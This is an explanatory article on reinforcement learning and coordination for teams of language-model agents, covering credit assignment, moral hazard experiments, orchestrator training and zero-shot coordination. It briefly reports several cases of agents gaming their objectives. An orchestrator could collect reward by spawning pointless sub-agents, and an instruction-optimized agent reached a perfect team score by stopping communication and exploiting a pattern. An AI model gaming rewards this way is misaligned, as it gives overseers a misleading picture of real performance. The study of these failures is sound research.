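### From one model to a team

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same task. The model writes G responses to one prompt, a program or another model scores each of them, and response i gets the advantage

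Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The group's mean does the job of a critic. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls a central critic expensive and unstable at the scale of LLMs.

Liu and colleagues extended the method to teams under the name MAGRPO. Every agent writes G responses to its own prompt. The agents' first responses together form one joint run, their second responses another, and so on. Each run earns a single team reward, and its advantage A is that reward minus the group's mean (MAGRPO doesn't divide by σ). Each agent then follows the gradient

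A ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

with the same A for everyone. Only the calculation of A needs the whole team's results, so each agent can act alone after training.

Suppose a coder has to fix a bug and a tester has to write tests for the fix. Four runs earn 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the mean is 0.75.

| Run | Coder | Tester | Team reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct fix | Writes nothing | 1 | 0.25 |
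| 2 | Wrong fix | Writes a useful test | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | Correct fix | Writes nothing | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Correct fix | Writes nothing | 1 | 0.25 |

The idle tester earns the same credit as the coder who did the work, and the only useful test gets a large penalty.

This error is mostly noise. If the tests have no effect on the reward, useful tests and empty responses have the same average advantage over many runs. But the groups are small, often four to eight runs, and the noise grows with the size of the team. If the reward is a sum of equally variable, independent contributions, an agent's teammates cause half of the variance in the reward in a team of two and 90% in a team of ten. More data would average out the noise, but it wouldn't teach the tester to write useful tests, because the tests still wouldn't affect the reward.

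Giving each agent its own reward can make matters worse. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a team earns 10 if both agents choose A, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose a developer splits those totals like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **B** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both choose A, either agent gains 1 by switching to B. The Nash equilibria are therefore the two outcomes with a total of 7, and one in which the agents choose at random, with an average total of 6. If each agent receives the whole team's reward, neither has a reason to leave the best outcome.

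### What MAGRPO gained over one model

Liu and colleagues first trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks. When the pair summarized Reddit posts, it scored 94.5 on a normalized scale, against 36.7 for a single Qwen3-4B. Most of the difference came from meeting the required lengths and format, on which the pair scored 98.7 and the single model 43.8. The single model had no training on this reward, so the comparison doesn't show that training two models works better than training one.

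In the coding experiment, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. In the single-turn version, neither saw the other's code. The reward depended on correct structure, valid syntax and passing tests, with a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. The experiment also included a trained single model. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed.

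| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained on the task | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, single turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Joint training was clearly better than prompting the same pair. The single-turn row is the closest comparison with one model, because the multi-turn pair also received error reports and could revise its code. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the single-turn pair did worse than the trained single model. With ten attempts per problem, the pair solved 71.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 84.6% for the single model. The pair did better than the single model on CoopHumanEval, which Liu and colleagues assembled from problems that divide naturally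 into two functions.

The main coder usually ended up adding a fallback or a wrapper around a helper that did the core work. This caution is a sensible response to partial information, since the main coder can't check whether the helper is correct.

### Keeping updates the same size

GRPO assumes that all the responses in a group answer the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* points out that a team's prompts differ by role and turn, and *MAS-OPD* (2026) adds that they also diverge between runs. If the coder writes broken code in one run, the tester starts from a worse position, so a low reward is weak evidence that the tester responded badly.

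Feng and colleagues studied a related problem, which is that some agents act mainly in runs that are going badly. In one of their teams, a verifier calls a search agent only when it wants more evidence. Let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over agent k's responses, while μ and σ are those of the whole group of runs. They show that the average squared size of agent k's update is proportional to

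(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

apart from a correction that is usually small. Suppose seven of eight runs succeed, and the search agent acts once in a successful run and once in the failed one. Then μ is 0.875 and μₖ is 0.5, and the ratio is 3.6. In training, such mismatches produced sudden spikes in the size of the updates.

Their method, Dr. MAS, replaces μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ, which brings the ratio back to 1. This makes the agents' updates comparable in size but doesn't assign credit. In the table of four runs above, each agent acts once per run, so both agents have the same mean and standard deviation, and the idle tester still gets as much credit as the coder.

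Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier on math problems, and a team of three on questions that required searching. In some runs the agents shared one set of weights, and in others each had its own. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Shared weights: GRPO | Shared weights: Dr. MAS | Separate weights: GRPO | Separate weights: Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
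| Math, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline gains over GRPO, 5.6% in math and 15.2% in search, are relative. In percentage points they are 3.2 and 5.3. Three quarters of the search gain comes from the run in which GRPO fell to 28.0 because the team had stopped calling its search agent. In the other three search comparisons, Dr. MAS gained about 2 points, so the method seems to be most valuable for preventing that kind of collapse.

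### Training agents to track the task and their partner

When a task takes several turns, a single score at the end gives little guidance about the early turns. A critic can provide that guidance, but it has to extract the state of the task from long conversations. Chen and colleagues' method, BCMAAC, gives the critic a more compact input by using a small recurrent network to summarize what each agent knows. Both the agent and the central critic use this summary.

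During training, this network also has to predict two things:

- **The task's hidden state**, such as which pillars will support a bridge or which facts a partner still needs.
- **The partner's action**, sorted into four types such as moving or communicating.

These are the two things each agent in the tiger problem had to estimate. The simulator provides the correct answers after each episode. Once training ends, each agent keeps its own summary network, and developers discard the critic and the predictions.

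Chen and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen3-4B agents on six tasks of two to four turns. They compared BCMAAC with a single agent trained by an actor-critic method and with MAAC, which trains a pair of agents using an ordinary central critic. Scores are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Cases for training / testing | One trained agent | MAAC | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 / 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
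| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 6 / 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Answering from English and Chinese sources | 120 / 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Answering from text and tables | 30 / 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 25 / 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Reorganizing files | 22 / 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

In the file task, one agent could only read and the other could only write, so they had to pass every path between them. The single agent did not have to do this, and it beat MAAC. It also beat MAAC when the sources were in two languages.

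The gains from BCMAAC are large, but their cause is uncertain. Unlike MAAC, the method gets a structured summary of each agent's information and training labels taken from the hidden state. Removing either type of prediction lowered the scores on all six tasks, but no experiment removed both while keeping the structured input. The bridge result also comes from only three test maps. Labels for the hidden state are much harder to get outside a simulator, since nobody records which facts a coding agent's partner still needs.

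### Removing or replacing one agent's message

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) takes the counterfactual comparisons used with small networks and applies them to messages between language models. Two to six speakers each see one view of a scene and write a message, ideally no longer than 60 words. A listener that sees no images reads the messages and answers a multiple-choice question. The reward R is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct answer. The speakers share one set of trained weights, and the listener's weights stay fixed.

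They compared three ways to assign credit:

- **Joint credit** gives every speaker the GRPO advantage, as in the tester example.
- **Removal credit** adds a bonus proportional to R − R₋ᵢ, where R₋ᵢ is the reward when the listener doesn't get speaker i's message.
- **Replacement credit** is R minus the average reward when other messages from the same speaker, taken from other runs, replace the one it sent.

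In the earlier example, removal credit would give the idle tester no bonus but would leave it the shared 0.25. Replacement credit would give it 0, because swapping one of its responses for another never changes the reward. In theory, then, replacement credit handles free-riding better.

It did worst in the experiment. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the 677 test questions that required visual information.

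| System | Accuracy (%) | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model that sees every view | 38.7 | – |
| Speakers with removal credit | 35.2 | 108.0 |
| Speakers with joint credit | 34.7 | 48.6 |
| Untrained speakers | 28.7 | 43.5 |
| Speakers with replacement credit | 21.9 | 131.7 |

Removal credit beat joint credit by half a point, or about three questions, and its messages were more than twice as long. On a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, joint credit did best, but changing the set of training questions moved its accuracy by 6.1 points, more than any difference between credit rules in that test. Replacement credit had only one run on one model, so its failure may not generalize.

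Another run showed free-riding directly. Chaudhuri and Ghosh added training questions that the listener could answer without a description of the images. The speakers' messages shrank from 108 words to 29, and accuracy on the questions that did need images fell to 27.2%, slightly below the accuracy with untrained speakers. This happened under removal credit, which is supposed to measure each speaker's contribution. The remedy that worked was leaving out the questions that didn't require the speakers' help.

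Removal also fails when agents duplicate each other's work. If either of two messages would be enough for a correct answer, removing one changes nothing, so neither speaker gets a bonus. *Shapley values* handle this case by averaging an agent's added value over every order in which the agents could join the team, which gives each of the two speakers half the credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a method that applies them to LLM teams with tools. An exact calculation needs the reward for every subset of the team, which means 4 rewards for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Each evaluation took little compute in the image task because the listener only had to reread the messages. In a coding team, removing one message may mean rerunning all the work that followed it.

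The preference-learning approach from the first section doesn't solve the credit problem either, because a comparison between two joint solutions shows which one is better but not which agent made it better.

### How fair the comparisons with one model are

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the tasks are short.

| Experiment | Model size | Team | Length | Single model for comparison |
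|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, writing | 1.7B | 2 | 1 turn | 4B, untrained |
| Liu and colleagues, coding | 3B | 2 | 1 turn, or several with feedback | 7B, trained |
| Feng and colleagues, math | 4B, 8B | 2 | Rounds of solving and checking | Same size, trained |
| Feng and colleagues, search | 3B, 7B | 3 | Up to 4 turns | Same size, trained |
| Chen and colleagues | 4B | 2 | 2–4 turns | Same size, trained |
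| Chaudhuri and Ghosh | 8B | 2–6 speakers and a listener | 1 message each | Same size, untrained |

Chaudhuri and Ghosh report that training closed 60–65% of the gap between the speakers and a single model that sees everything. But they trained only the speakers, and the same training might also have improved the single model and widened the gap again.

Feng and colleagues avoided that problem, but they didn't give both sides the same number of tokens. Every math answer from the team takes at least one attempt and one check, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation. Chen and colleagues appear to have set the same turn limit for one agent as for a pair, which would let the pair take twice as many actions. That alone could explain a good part of the pair's advantage in gathering resources.

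A stricter test would give the team and the single model the same token budget in both training and use. The existing results support comparisons between ways of training a team better than they support the claim that a team beats a single model.

### When helping a teammate is costly

A coding agent that checks a colleague's work uses its own tokens, but the benefit goes to the colleague or the whole team. Economists call this problem *moral hazard in teams*: members do too little because their effort is hidden from others and they get only a share of what it produces. Malenfant built a game to test whether language models behave this way (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026).

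Each of two agents has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent first chooses between answering an easy question of its own for a reward of 0.35 and giving up that reward to make a query about its partner's options. It can then post a warning. An agent gets 0.15 if its final choice is the best of its safe options. If both agents choose correctly, each also gets 0.5 as its share of the team's reward.

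In the main version, the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, so an agent without a warning would normally choose it. With a query cost of 0.10, the payoffs are then:

| | Query | Own question |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Own question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, in which querying is better only if the partner also queries. If the cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since each agent would gain by leaving the query to the other. Above 0.30, both do better by answering their own questions.

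At a cost of 0.10, the results varied widely:

| Model | Queries (%) | Team success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 77.8 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0 | 27.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
| Fable 5 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Random valid actions | 55.8 | 11.7 |

Of the 14 open-weight models, 11 succeeded less than 2% of the time. Low success sometimes had causes other than shirking. Muse and Fable followed the required output format less than half the time, and some smaller models queried often but failed to pass on what they learned.

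When the cost of querying was higher, GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 98.9% of the time at 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30, and the rate fell to 4.4% only at 0.40. It mostly did what was best for the pair over the range of costs where a selfish player would shirk.

In a second test, Malenfant gave the models an explicit private payoff, scripted the partner to do its part, and varied α, the model's share of the team's reward. Querying always helped the team but raised the model's own payoff only if α was above 0.35 plus the query cost. Sol always queried just above that threshold and never just below it. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some of their written explanations prioritized protecting the partner from an unsafe choice. Whether a model shirks thus depends on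 the objective it is given, and models differ in how strictly they follow a selfish one.

Malenfant also trained some of the smaller models. Training SmolLM3-3B to imitate scripted examples of querying, warning and choosing raised its team success from 0.9% to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the success rate. It rewarded a valid format and the intended actions, so it doesn't test whether a shared team reward teaches agents to shirk.

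### Learning from feedback in words

A team can also learn without changing its weights. In a method called GEPA, a model reads records and scores from earlier games and rewrites its own instructions. Malenfant used GEPA to raise Muse Spark's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions were to treat the option that looked most valuable as unsafe and pick the next one.

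That rule worked only because the game assigned the unsafe option in a pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to 0%. With its original instructions, the same model scored 89.1% and 100% in those versions. A developer who watched only the team's score during optimization would have seen a perfect score and missed that the agents had stopped communicating.

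Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. For each case it compares the score after a query with the best score without one:

value of the query = score with the query − best score without it

A query earns credit only if this value is positive in every version of the case. This is removal credit with the added requirement that the information must matter whatever the hidden facts are. The model still receives the feedback as text and uses it to revise its instructions. Muse and Opus then succeeded in 100% of games in all three versions. OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time in the original version but succeeded in only 42.2% of games, because it often failed to pass on or use the answers.

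### Training the orchestrator

The tasks described so far fix each agent's role in advance. An orchestrator has to decide how many agents to use and what each should do, so its training method also has to reward dividing the work well.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model (2026) to act as an orchestrator, which creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel. The sub-agents' weights stay frozen, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations. This makes training a single-agent problem, with no non-stationarity and no need to divide credit between the orchestrator and its sub-agents. But the sub-agents can't learn to write more useful reports for the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a different design, in which one model acts as both planner and worker, and training updates the same weights for both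 roles.

Moonshot found that rewarding only the final result often led the orchestrator to do everything itself, one step at a time, so it added a small reward for starting sub-agents. Because the orchestrator could collect this reward by starting pointless sub-agents, Moonshot also rewarded subtasks that sub-agents finished. It phased out both rewards during training. Moonshot also measured the length of each stage by its slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents working in parallel take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 20 steps, instead of the 33 it would take in sequence. Dividing the work unevenly therefore saves less time than dividing it evenly.

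On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without them. But a single agent that could clear old material from its context scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require a team. This fits the theory that teams can help when one agent's context is too small. Speed was the clearer benefit, as parallel sub-agents finished up to 4.5 times faster.

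### Self-play and reasoning

*SPIRAL* (2025) used self-play to train language models on simple two-player zero-sum games, mainly to see whether this would improve their reasoning on other tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

The two sides of a game can have different chances of winning. In three-card Kuhn poker, the player who acts first is at a disadvantage. *SPIRAL* therefore compared each result with a running average for the same game and side, much as Dr. MAS compares each agent with its own results. Without this correction, the models eventually stopped writing out their reasoning.

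Training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone improved its results on math tests by 8.6% and on general reasoning tests by 8.4%. The model also did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers found habits in its poker games that are also useful in math, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

However, a base model has had little training in step-by-step reasoning, so many kinds of practice might bring out abilities it already has. When *SPIRAL* applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length, the average improvement was 2.0%.

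## Tests of coordination between agents that never trained together

Agents that train together can settle on conventions during training, but an agent that meets another developer's agent has not had that chance. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced this problem as *zero-shot coordination* in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). In this setting, developers may agree beforehand on a general method for producing agents, but not on how to play any particular game, and the agents cannot practice together.

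Researchers measure success by comparing *self-play*, in which an agent plays with its training partner or a copy of itself, with *cross-play*, in which it plays with an independently produced partner. If πᵢ¹ and πᵢ² are agent i's policies in the two roles and J is the team's average reward, then

cross-play(i, j) = ½ [ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

A high self-play score with a low cross-play score means that the agents depend on conventions that outsiders don't share.

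### Other-play and the lever game

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine and receive 1. But two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. Agents that never trained together do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever.

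*Other-play* is a training method that finds this solution. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are relabelings φ of the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Other-play maximizes

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

so the agent trains with a partner that follows the same policy under shuffled labels. If the policy is to pull the third lever, the partner pulls each of the nine equally often, and the pair earns 0.11. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing it still earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues proved that if both developers use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another method, and no other such arrangement pays more. The proof assumes that labels carry no meaning, which is rarely true for language models.

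### Hanabi, the standard harder test

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own. They must play the cards in each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and a team that makes three mistakes loses. A hint uses up a token and can only point out all the cards of one color or number in a player's hand. Good teams therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

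In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the colors during training. The table gives average scores for two players.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading method in 2019 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
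| SAD with extra training in judging cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| IPPO with a small bonus for randomness | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO with a larger bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The last two rows come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). The method rewards agents for acting randomly during training, and afterwards they always take their most probable action. For policies stored as tables, the paper proves that a large enough bonus for randomness makes training reach the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. With four players, the larger bonus raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

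Unlike other-play, this method doesn't require a list of the game's symmetries. It can fail when the best plan depends on a predictable partner, because the bonus makes partners too random for that plan to succeed during training.

Other-play also seemed to help agents coordinate with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

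### Nine small games for language models

Unlike these networks, language models haven't trained on the game and can use the words in its description. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the rules and the history and chooses one action at a time. A *code agent* writes a program for both roles before the game, and the researchers then pair one role from its program with the other role from another agent's program. The researchers prompted both kinds to coordinate with independently produced partners.

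The code agents used Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. To save money, the researchers ran text agents in all nine games with only two models and used the same model in both roles. The table shows how often these pairs scored at or below a failure threshold for each game.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
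| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal one player sees, or pay to show it | 53 | 9 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | Solve a similar problem over ten rounds | 4 | 16 |
| The same, permuted signals | Do so when the sender can't see its own signal | 8 | 14 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one convention is best | 23 | 10 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two conventions are equally good | 21 | 20 |
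| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14 | 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places through a one-lane stretch | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix Game | Choose the same cell in a grid of similar ones | 34 | 22 |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers over ten rounds, each seeing a different order | 2 | 2 |

### Cat and Dog

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal, either a cat or a dog, that Bob can't see. She can turn a light on or leave it off for a reward of 0, remove the wall between them for −5, or quit for 1. If she doesn't quit, Bob either guesses the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5.

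Two codes work equally well, one in which "on" means cat and one in which it means dog. If Bob is equally likely to use either, signaling and guessing earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns −5 + 10 = 5 for certain. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability p, signaling earns 20p − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only when p is above 0.75.

The code agents rarely allowed for this uncertainty. Their programs averaged 9.75 in self-play but −0.51 with another model's program, about what randomly chosen codes would earn. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 with programs from other runs of the same model, although the researchers tested only a few such pairs.

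The text agents tended to treat an arbitrary code as the natural one. In the game quoted in the first section, Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" to mean cat, while its partner, GPT-5.2, called "on" for dog "the natural convention". Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't use a code. They turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at most 11%. More reasoning also had mixed effects:

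| Wall removed (%) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to act as if a shared code existed. The researchers report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its differences are within the margin of error.

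Changing the wording also affected behavior, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" made the GPT models remove the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It therefore had no code for distinguishing the animals, even though a copy would be the ideal partner for one.

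### When labels help and when they compete

Labels can help agents that never trained together coordinate, if they all interpret the labels the same way. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and signals with A, B or C. Two ways of matching signals to cards are worth 10, and a safe choice, B, is worth 8. Most code agents followed alphabetical order, pairing A with card 1 and C with card 2, and averaged 9.53 with other models' programs. Other-play would have scored only 8, because it ignores labels.

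Only one code always scores 10 in the original Tiny Hanabi, and it pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs used this code and others used alphabetical order, so the average score between models fell to 6.48. In another test, agents had to choose between a lever with a slightly higher payoff and one with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

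Alphabetical order can also fail as a rule when agents read the same game in different languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so two agents could both apply the rule and still disagree.

### A shared text of coordination principles

The researchers' remedy is a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that all developers would add to their agents' prompts. Under the handwritten version, agents should avoid any action that relies on a code with an equivalent alternative, or on roles that the players could swap.

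In the game Cat and Dog, this worked very well for text agents. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. The average score was 3.3 without the text and exactly 5 with it, because every Alice removed the wall. Giving the agents examples of good play from three other games raised the average only to 4.3.

Across the nine games, the text reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. Average scores give a less favorable picture:

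| Average score | Grok: without | Grok: with | GPT-5.2: without | GPT-5.2: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −13.00 | −13.72 |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In Ad Hoc Conventions, the players had time to build a code over ten rounds, but the text led them to take the safe 5 in every round. This eliminated failures but reduced their reward by up to half. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because both players often waited for the other to cross. Its average score still rose, because waiting loses far fewer points than breaking the bridge, which carries a 1,000-point penalty.

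Code agents benefited less from the text. Their average score when paired with other models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog but fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the alphabetical code had worked.

A language model also wrote and revised a version of the principles, using scores from Cat and Dog and from Brittle Bridge. Under this version, agents should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok more than the handwritten version did when Grok played as a text agent, and it slightly improved play between different models' programs.

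### Language models in Hanabi

Neither text improved scores in a smaller Hanabi with three colors, three numbers and a maximum of 9 points. Many failures came from conflicting conventions. The player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving it had not intended that. Avoiding arbitrary conventions helps little here, because hints carry too little information without them. Networks trained with a large bonus for randomness average 7.7 points in this version, well above the language models.

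Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in full Hanabi. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points when playing with copies of themselves, even though the scoring was lenient. Teams kept their points after three mistakes, whereas studies of trained networks usually score such games as 0.

Mixing models did little harm. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini 14.9, and replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini gave a score in between. By contrast, networks from separate self-play runs usually score far lower together than either does with its own training partners. The language models may share some conventions from human writing about the game, or they may use so few conventions that a mismatch rarely matters. The experiment covered only one pair of models, both now old, and can't distinguish between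 these explanations.

### Conventions that form through repeated play

Agents that meet repeatedly don't need to guess a convention correctly the first time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each population, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each player picked one of ten letters, and both earned 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population.

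All four models tested reached a single convention across the whole population. Three did so by the 15th round, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed.

The populations favored certain letters, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% of the time by the third. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, returned to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in 45.1%. Later games amplified this difference, so testing single agents without a history would not have revealed it.

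The researchers also added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share of the population needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the biases differ between models and are hard to trace to memorized text. Agents that agree because they recognize the game still end up with a shared convention, so the dispute matters mainly for predicting what agents would do in situations their training data doesn't describe.

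### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how large a group of agents can be and still agree in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again. The agents had no memory, received no reward and were not told to agree.

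Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [ tanh(βm) + 1 ]

where β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion 60% of the time when β is 1 and 80% when β is 3.5.

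A small majority grows only if β is above 1. If opinions are counted as +1 and −1, an agent's new opinion averages tanh(βm), which is about βm when m is small. When β is below 1, βm is closer to zero than m, so the majority shrinks.

Full agreement requires a larger β. Near consensus, each agent picks the minority opinion with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

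For most models, β also fell as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and attributed the limit to how agents perceive the group. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, so trouble counting opinions probably doesn't fully explain the limit.

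This kind of agreement is not necessarily desirable. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo says that conformity alone could lead individually well-aligned agents to a harmful consensus.

### Agents from different developers in one system

Both population studies filled each group with copies of one model, so they don't show whether mixed groups would agree as easily. The Oxford tests are more relevant to first meetings between different models, and they suggest that developers should write down important conventions instead of relying on agents to guess them. In Cat and Dog, adding the line "light on means cat" would let the players earn 10 instead of the safe 5. A written rule can also assign agents different roles, which wouldn't happen if they all followed the majority.

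Where no written convention exists, agents can confirm what a signal means before acting on it, or try it first on something unimportant. General principles are a weaker substitute, and their value depends on which agents adopt them. For example, if Alice removes the wall, she earns 5 with any partner who names the animal they can now see. If only Bob follows the principles and Alice sends a signal, his best option is to quit for 0.5.

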